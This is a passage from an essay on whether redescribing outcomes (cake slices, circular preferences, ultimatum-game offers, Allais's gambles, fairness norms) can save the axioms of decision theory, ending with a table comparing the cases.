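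Sen had earlier given an example with slices of cake, which *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines in detail. A polite person choosing first takes the middle slice when there are three sizes, but the small slice when there are only the small and middle ones. This violates the contraction property, which requires that someone who chooses an option from a large set still choose it after other options are removed. No ranking of slices by size fits both choices, but a ranking that puts "the second-largest slice" above "the largest slice" does.

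In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as distinct only when some difference between them could give a person a rational preference for one of them. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes Broome's example of a man called Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a circle, so they violate transitivity. Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. Broome's rule lets us count "staying at home" as two outcomes only if it is rational for Maurice to mind looking cowardly. If it is, he can rank one of them first and the other last without any circle.

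Moral philosophers have a similar technique called consequentializing, which turns a duty into a ranking of outcomes. Suppose Ann believes that she must not take more than her share, even if doing so would stop two other people from taking more than theirs. If outcomes are ranked by the number of unfair acts, the better outcome is the one in which she takes more, because it contains one unfair act instead of two. In work that began in the 1990s, James Dreier and later Douglas Portmore argued for rankings that differ from person to person. Ann can then rank an outcome in which she acts unfairly below one in which two other people do. Portmore argues that every plausible moral theory has a counterpart of this kind that permits exactly the same acts.

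Campbell Brown replied in 2011 that the technique fails for some theories, such as one on which sometimes every available act is wrong, because a ranking of a few options always puts at least one of them at the top. Brown also requires a single ranking for everyone. That rules out Ann's ranking, but it doesn't restrict utility functions, since each person has their own. Duties are therefore easier to write into utility functions than into a shared ranking. But a utility function written this way matches a duty only in which acts it ranks highest, so Heath's Ann, who shares a windfall because she accepts a rule, gets the same function as someone who simply likes sharing.

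### If any difference may count

If we can add anything to the description of an outcome, including the list of available options and the date, a utility function can fit every possible pattern of choice. We describe each option as "this option, from this list, on this day", and give it a utility of 1 if Ben chose it and 0 if he didn't. No outcome appears on two lists, so the utilities can't conflict. Ben could accept 2 coins on Mondays and refuse them on Tuesdays, and a utility function would still fit his choices. In 1975 the psychologist Amos Tversky warned that without constraints on redescription, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

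Broome's rule is one such constraint. It allows the description of an outcome to include alternatives and intentions, because Ben can reasonably care about such things, for example whether Ann could have offered him five coins. It excludes the day of the week, because it would be unreasonable for him to care about that. The same is probably true of most labels, such as whether a form calls his refusal "rejecting the offer" or "reducing the payoff".

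This creates a problem for the classical view. The utility theorem doesn't limit what people may care about, which fits the view, associated with David Hume, that any preference is rational if it is consistent with the person's other preferences. Broome argues that nobody can hold that view and also treat transitivity as a real requirement, because a person with circular preferences can always claim to see another difference between outcomes. Anyone who adopts Broome's rule has to decide what it is rational to care about before writing down a utility function, and can't use the function to decide it.

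Dreier suggested in 1996 that the person's own preferences should instead determine which outcomes count as different. We can ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and the kind of staying at home he would experience if the alternative were Rome. If he prefers that kind of staying at home, the distinction is real for him. Mamou objects that this question doesn't uncover the reason for the circle. Mauricette has the same three preferences as Maurice, but hers form a circle because she feels homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. For her, "visiting Rome" covers two outcomes, rather than "staying at home", so her answer about staying at home is irrelevant. To ask the right question, we would already need to know why she chooses as she does.

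Baccelli and Mongin consider a rule based on actual preferences the best available, but they say it can be hard to apply. Someone may say they would have regretted a choice but not divide outcomes the way a theorist does.

These difficulties are real, but the emptiness objection proves less than it seems to. Suppose Ann can offer Ben any whole number of coins from 1 to 10. He can accept or reject each offer, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of reply. An unrestricted utility function over narrow outcomes can fit every pattern, because it can rank each division above or below 0–0, the result of rejection, independently of the others. Narrow outcomes alone therefore don't make the theory testable within a single game.

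Bicchieri's function uses wide outcomes, since it includes what the local norm assigns to Ben, yet it rules out almost all patterns. If the norm is an even split, it allows only the five of the 1,024 patterns in which Ben accepts every offer at or above some minimum, and that minimum is no higher than 5.

The same holds across games. In the four small ultimatum games of Falk and colleagues, a responder's replies to the 8–2 offer can follow 16 patterns. Leaving ties aside, a utility function over narrow outcomes is consistent with only two of them, always accepting and always rejecting. An unrestricted function over wide outcomes is consistent with all 16. Falk and Fischbacher's theory of reciprocity is consistent with three: the same two, and rejecting the offer only when the proposer could have split the points evenly. Because the theory rules out the other 13 patterns, responders' replies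 can contradict it, and the replies in the three games without an even split do count as evidence against it.

So the content comes from restrictions on the utility function, whichever outcomes it ranges over. In a reply to Baccelli and Mongin, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz favours keeping the simple rule of maximizing expected utility and constraining the utility function. Schwarz allows that defining utility only over material goods and changing the rule instead may be more convenient for some purposes, and regrets that both projects are called expected utility theory.

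Baccelli and Mongin have a subtler complaint, which applies even to sensible redescriptions. After we redescribe the slices of cake, the two plates have no option in common, so the polite person satisfies the contraction property only because it no longer applies to these choices. Baccelli and Mongin want a redescription from which the puzzling choices follow.

Baccelli and Mongin examine a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura in which a norm forbids certain options and the person picks the best of the rest. If the norm forbids taking the largest slice and the person likes cake, the theory implies both of the polite choices and predicts that someone faced with four slices will take the second largest. Baccelli and Mongin object that the contraction property, restated for permitted options, holds only because it doesn't apply. This objection matters to someone who wants to defend the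 property, but less to someone who wants to represent what the person cares about, because the prediction about four slices could still prove false.

### Combinations that cannot occur

The utility theorem needs more than a ranking of the outcomes that people actually face. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version requires preferences between all lotteries over those outcomes, with any probabilities. Savage's version assumes that for each outcome there is an act that produces it in every state of the world, as described in Encyclopedia.com's article *Decision Theory*.

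Wide outcomes make some of these acts and lotteries impossible. Suppose one outcome is that Ann slights Ben by offering him 2 coins when she could have offered 5. Savage's version then requires an act that leads to this outcome even in states where Ann can only offer 2 coins, but in those states her offer isn't a slight.

The coin toss raises a worse problem. Let one outcome be "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" and another "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss". In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, the mother must rank a lottery with a 90 percent chance of the first and a 10 percent chance of the second. In that lottery the children don't have equal chances, so neither outcome can occur as described.

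One reply is that people can compare things that nobody could offer them. Ben can say whether he would rather receive 2 coins from an Ann who had no choice or from one who did, and the Zurich students who rated the kindness of various divisions had no trouble with such questions. Dreier's test relies on such answers. Mamou finds it implausible that people must evaluate many impossible pairs before anyone can call their preferences rational. The answers are also weaker evidence than choices, since people give up nothing by giving them.

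We can often avoid the impossible comparison by comparing each outcome with the same third option. Suppose Ann can give Ben 5 coins in a dictator game and decides to give him 3. The experimenter tells Ben this and offers him 1 coin to leave without the 3. If he finds the two equally good, he minds the slight as much as losing 2 coins. Experimenters could measure how much he minds other slights the same way. This method fails for the fair toss, because there the probability is part of the outcome.

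We can also use a theorem from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. In this theory, people rank propositions, meaning things that may turn out to be true, so it doesn't need acts that produce the same outcome in every state. Stefánsson (2015) extends the theory to let the value of what happens depend on what could have happened, and argues that it then captures common intuitions about fair chances better than classical decision theory does. For example, the mother can value Ann's getting the treat more highly if Ben could have got it. However, preferences usually determine utilities less precisely in Jeffrey's theory than in von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

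*Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) discusses a book by Richard Bradley that uses Jeffrey's theory throughout and largely endorses redescription. So the objection about impossible combinations doesn't defeat the defence, but it means that someone who includes chances in outcomes can't simply cite the original theorem.

### From one game to the next

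A utility function that fits people's choices in one game may not fit their choices in another. Capraro and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy in which only one of two players, the sender, knew how much each of two options would pay them both. The sender told the other player which option would earn that player more, and the other player then chose. Many senders told the truth even when a lie would have earned them more. People behaved differently when they chose directly between the same pairs of payments, without sending a message, so a function fitted to those direct choices would mispredict the messages.

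We can repair the utility function by including in the outcome whether the player lied. Similarly, economists added the proposer's alternatives after seeing how responders treated 8–2 offers, and they would have to add the worst available option to explain why dictators give less when they can also take. If every new game requires another addition to the outcome, the function summarizes past experiments but does little to predict the next one.

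An ingredient is better supported, however, if it also predicts behavior in a game that didn't suggest it. In another kind of experiment, people roll a die under a cup and report the number, which determines their pay. The experimenter can't check any single report, but can compare all the reports with what fair dice would produce. People are honest surprisingly often, which a dislike of lying predicts with nothing further added. The evidence for inequity aversion parameters is weaker, since Fehr and Schmidt used different proportions of types for the ultimatum game and for employment contracts.

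Baccelli and Mongin propose a stricter test of a redescription, which is whether it still works once it is developed into a full theory. They apply this test to the gambles Allais used to challenge the independence axiom. In each of two choices, a person draws one of 100 numbered balls. The table gives the prizes in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer gamble | 100 | 100 | 100 |
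| First choice, riskier gamble | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer gamble | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier gamble | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Many people take the safer gamble in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. No utility function over money fits this pattern, because the two choices differ only on balls 12 to 100, where both gambles in each choice pay the same. A popular redescription adds regret to the outcome of winning nothing on ball 11. On this description, the person feels regret in the first choice, where they could have had 100 million for certain, but little or none in the second.

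Regret depends on what the other gamble would have paid on the same ball. For balls 1 to 11, this comparison is identical in both choices, and for the remaining balls there is nothing to regret. A person who consistently avoids regret will therefore take the safer gamble both times or the riskier one both times, so avoiding regret doesn't explain why people switch between them.

Including disappointment in the outcomes works better, because disappointment depends on what the same gamble could have paid. The riskier gamble pays 139 million on average in the first choice and 50 million in the second, so winning nothing is more disappointing in the first. This produces the right pattern, but only by letting the prizes on balls 12 to 100 affect the choice, which violates the principle that the redescription was meant to save.

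Economists who fully developed theories of fairness faced similar trade-offs. Saito's function represents a preference for tossing a coin but violates the independence axiom, and reciprocity theories make Ben's utility depend on what he thinks Ann expected. "Ben minds being slighted" is plausible, but it is about as informative as "zero with regret" until someone specifies how much he minds and which offers count as slights.

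### What a complete function leaves open

Sometimes the description of an outcome leaves out a belief. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would decline if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The person still likes tea but has learned something about the host. Baccelli and Mongin follow an analysis by Bossert in which "going to tea" is an uncertain option from the start, since it may mean tea in a respectable house or in a house where people take cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes only the person's information, not their ranking of these outcomes.

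Levine's account of the 8–2 offer works similarly. Ben cares what kind of person Ann is, and the options she had matter to him only as evidence of that.

Suppose that Ann's and Ben's functions include everything they care about. The demand game still has several divisions that neither player can improve on alone, just as it had three when the players disliked inequality. Adding the local norm doesn't necessarily narrow these down. Suppose Ann is the elder in the town where elders get 7 of the 10 coins. Using Bicchieri's function, let each player lose *k* coins' worth of utility for every coin their share falls below what the norm assigns them, and let disagreement be worth 0.

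If *k* is 1, Ben prefers any share of at least 2 coins to nothing, and Ann any share of at least 4. The five divisions that give Ben between 2 and 6 coins are therefore all equilibria, even though both utility functions include the norm. The customary division is the only equilibrium if *k* is above 6, but then Ann would rather get nothing than 6 coins when the norm gives her 7, and few people are that attached to a custom. Even if Ann and Ben were, 7–3 would be the only equilibrium only because the town already had that norm. If the town's norm were an even split, the same two people would have different utility functions, and the only equilibrium would be 5–5.

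This shows that adding detail about outcomes isn't enough to let us infer the agreement from two people's functions. As before, it doesn't show that any value is missing, because the functions leave out what Ann and Ben expect of each other.

### The price of giving fairness its own weight

Someone who finds redescription too easy might leave fairness out of individual utilities and give it a weight of its own. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that this has an unwelcome consequence. Their subject is how to evaluate laws and policies, and their argument in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2000) runs as follows:

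1. If fairness has weight of its own, there must be two policies, Fair and Unfair, that leave everyone equally well off but differ in rank. Under Fair, for example, wrongdoers compensate their victims. Under Unfair they pay higher fines instead, and social insurance covers the victims. The evaluator ranks Fair higher.
2. A third policy, Unfair-II, is the same as Unfair except that it costs slightly less to run. Everyone gets an equal share of the saving, perhaps a penny.
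3. If the saving is small enough, the evaluator still ranks Fair above Unfair-II, because the difference in fairness is as large as before.
4. Everyone is better off under Unfair-II than under Fair. The evaluator therefore prefers a policy that is worse for everyone.

The loss can exceed a penny. Suppose a referee chooses a procedure for Ann and Ben by adding their utilities and giving a fair procedure one extra point. If the fair procedure is worth 5 to each of them, it scores 11. The referee will choose it over any unfair procedure worth less than 5.5 to each, so each could lose almost half a unit of utility. They could lose more if the referee gave fairness more weight.

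The argument is simpler when everyone is in the same position. Suppose all drivers are equally likely to cause an accident or to suffer one, and all face the same costs. If we choose a rule on grounds of fairness and it produces less total well-being than another rule would, every driver is worse off by the same amount.

Howard Chang, another legal scholar, accepted the proof of the general result but challenged two of its assumptions, including the assumption that fairness has more than infinitesimal weight. Kaplow and Shavell reply that without this assumption, saving each person a billionth of a cent could outweigh any amount of unfairness, and fairness would matter only when the options were otherwise exactly tied.

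The other assumption is that the ranking of two policies doesn't depend on which others are available. To defend it, Kaplow and Shavell imagine Bill, the richest person in a society where everyone else is close to starving. Policy A keeps things as they are. Policy B trivially violates one of Bill's rights and costs him a cent, but makes everyone else much better off. Policy C violates nobody's rights, costs Bill far more than a cent, and helps everyone else, though less than B does. On their reading of Chang, A beats B because of Bill's right, B beats C because everyone is better off under B, and C beats A because it produces more welfare. Chang would then choose A if only A and B were available, but B if all three were.

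Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of dependence absurd, although it closely resembles how the polite person chooses among slices of cake. They recognize that people may be upset when someone rejects a better option, but answer that their policies are complete descriptions, which already include any such feelings. This answer redescribes the outcomes, so their proof gives little support to anyone who considers redescription illegitimate.

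The result also doesn't apply to much of what people call fairness. Kaplow and Shavell count a taste for fairness as part of a person's well-being, so if Ann and Ben would each give up a penny for a fair procedure, an unfair one that saves each of them a penny doesn't make them better off. The result concerns only fairness beyond what the people affected would pay for. It also excludes principles about the distribution of income or well-being, and when Ann and Ben argue over equal shares, they are usually arguing about distribution.

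An advocate of fairness can also accept the conclusion that a just procedure may leave everyone a penny worse off. The two sides disagree about whether the procedure is worth that penny, so someone who thinks it is won't be moved by hearing that everyone loses one. This answer is harder to give when the losses are larger.

The proof concerns how someone ranks policies for a whole group, so it doesn't show that any one person's values fit a utility function. A person who follows rules in the way Heath describes needn't have a ranking of policies. Still, two such people can suffer a similar loss. If Ann and Ben both refuse on principle a procedure that would give each of them more of everything they want, both end up with less. A defender of wide outcomes would say that they got what they preferred, because their preferences included keeping to the principle.

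### The cases compared

The table below shows each case with its outcomes redescribed to include the norm. A utility function counts as fitting a case only if it rules out some patterns of behaviour, because an unrestricted function can fit any behaviour.

| Case | What the outcome must include | Does a utility function then fit? | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand game between players who want only coins | Nothing beyond the coins | Yes | Which of the eleven divisions they reach |
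| Low offers in the ultimatum game | Both players' payoffs | Mostly, if money can outweigh the dislike of inequality at high stakes | Why wording affects refusals |
| Lottery tickets with known prizes | Both prizes and both players' chances | Roughly | Why the rate of disagreement depended on what players knew about each other's knowledge |
| Divisions that groups learned in the laboratory | Nothing, if the players want only money | Yes | Which division a group comes to expect |
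| Norms in different societies | The local norm, for people who would pay to follow it | Yes, once we know the norm | Why a society has that norm and not another |
| The same 8–2 offer with different alternatives | The proposer's alternatives, intentions or character | Yes, though Ben's beliefs about Ann may enter his utility | Why labels matter even to someone deciding alone |
| A coin toss for one treat | Each child's chance of getting it | Yes, but not by the original theorem | Whether a chance is worth anything to the child who loses |
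| Two people who sincerely claim 60 percent each | What each considers fair | Yes for plain refusals, but not for accepting unfair offers with set probabilities | Which method they use to settle the dispute |
| Separately trained AI agents | Nothing, because the designers wrote the reward functions | Yes, by design | Why some pairs settled on X and others on Y |
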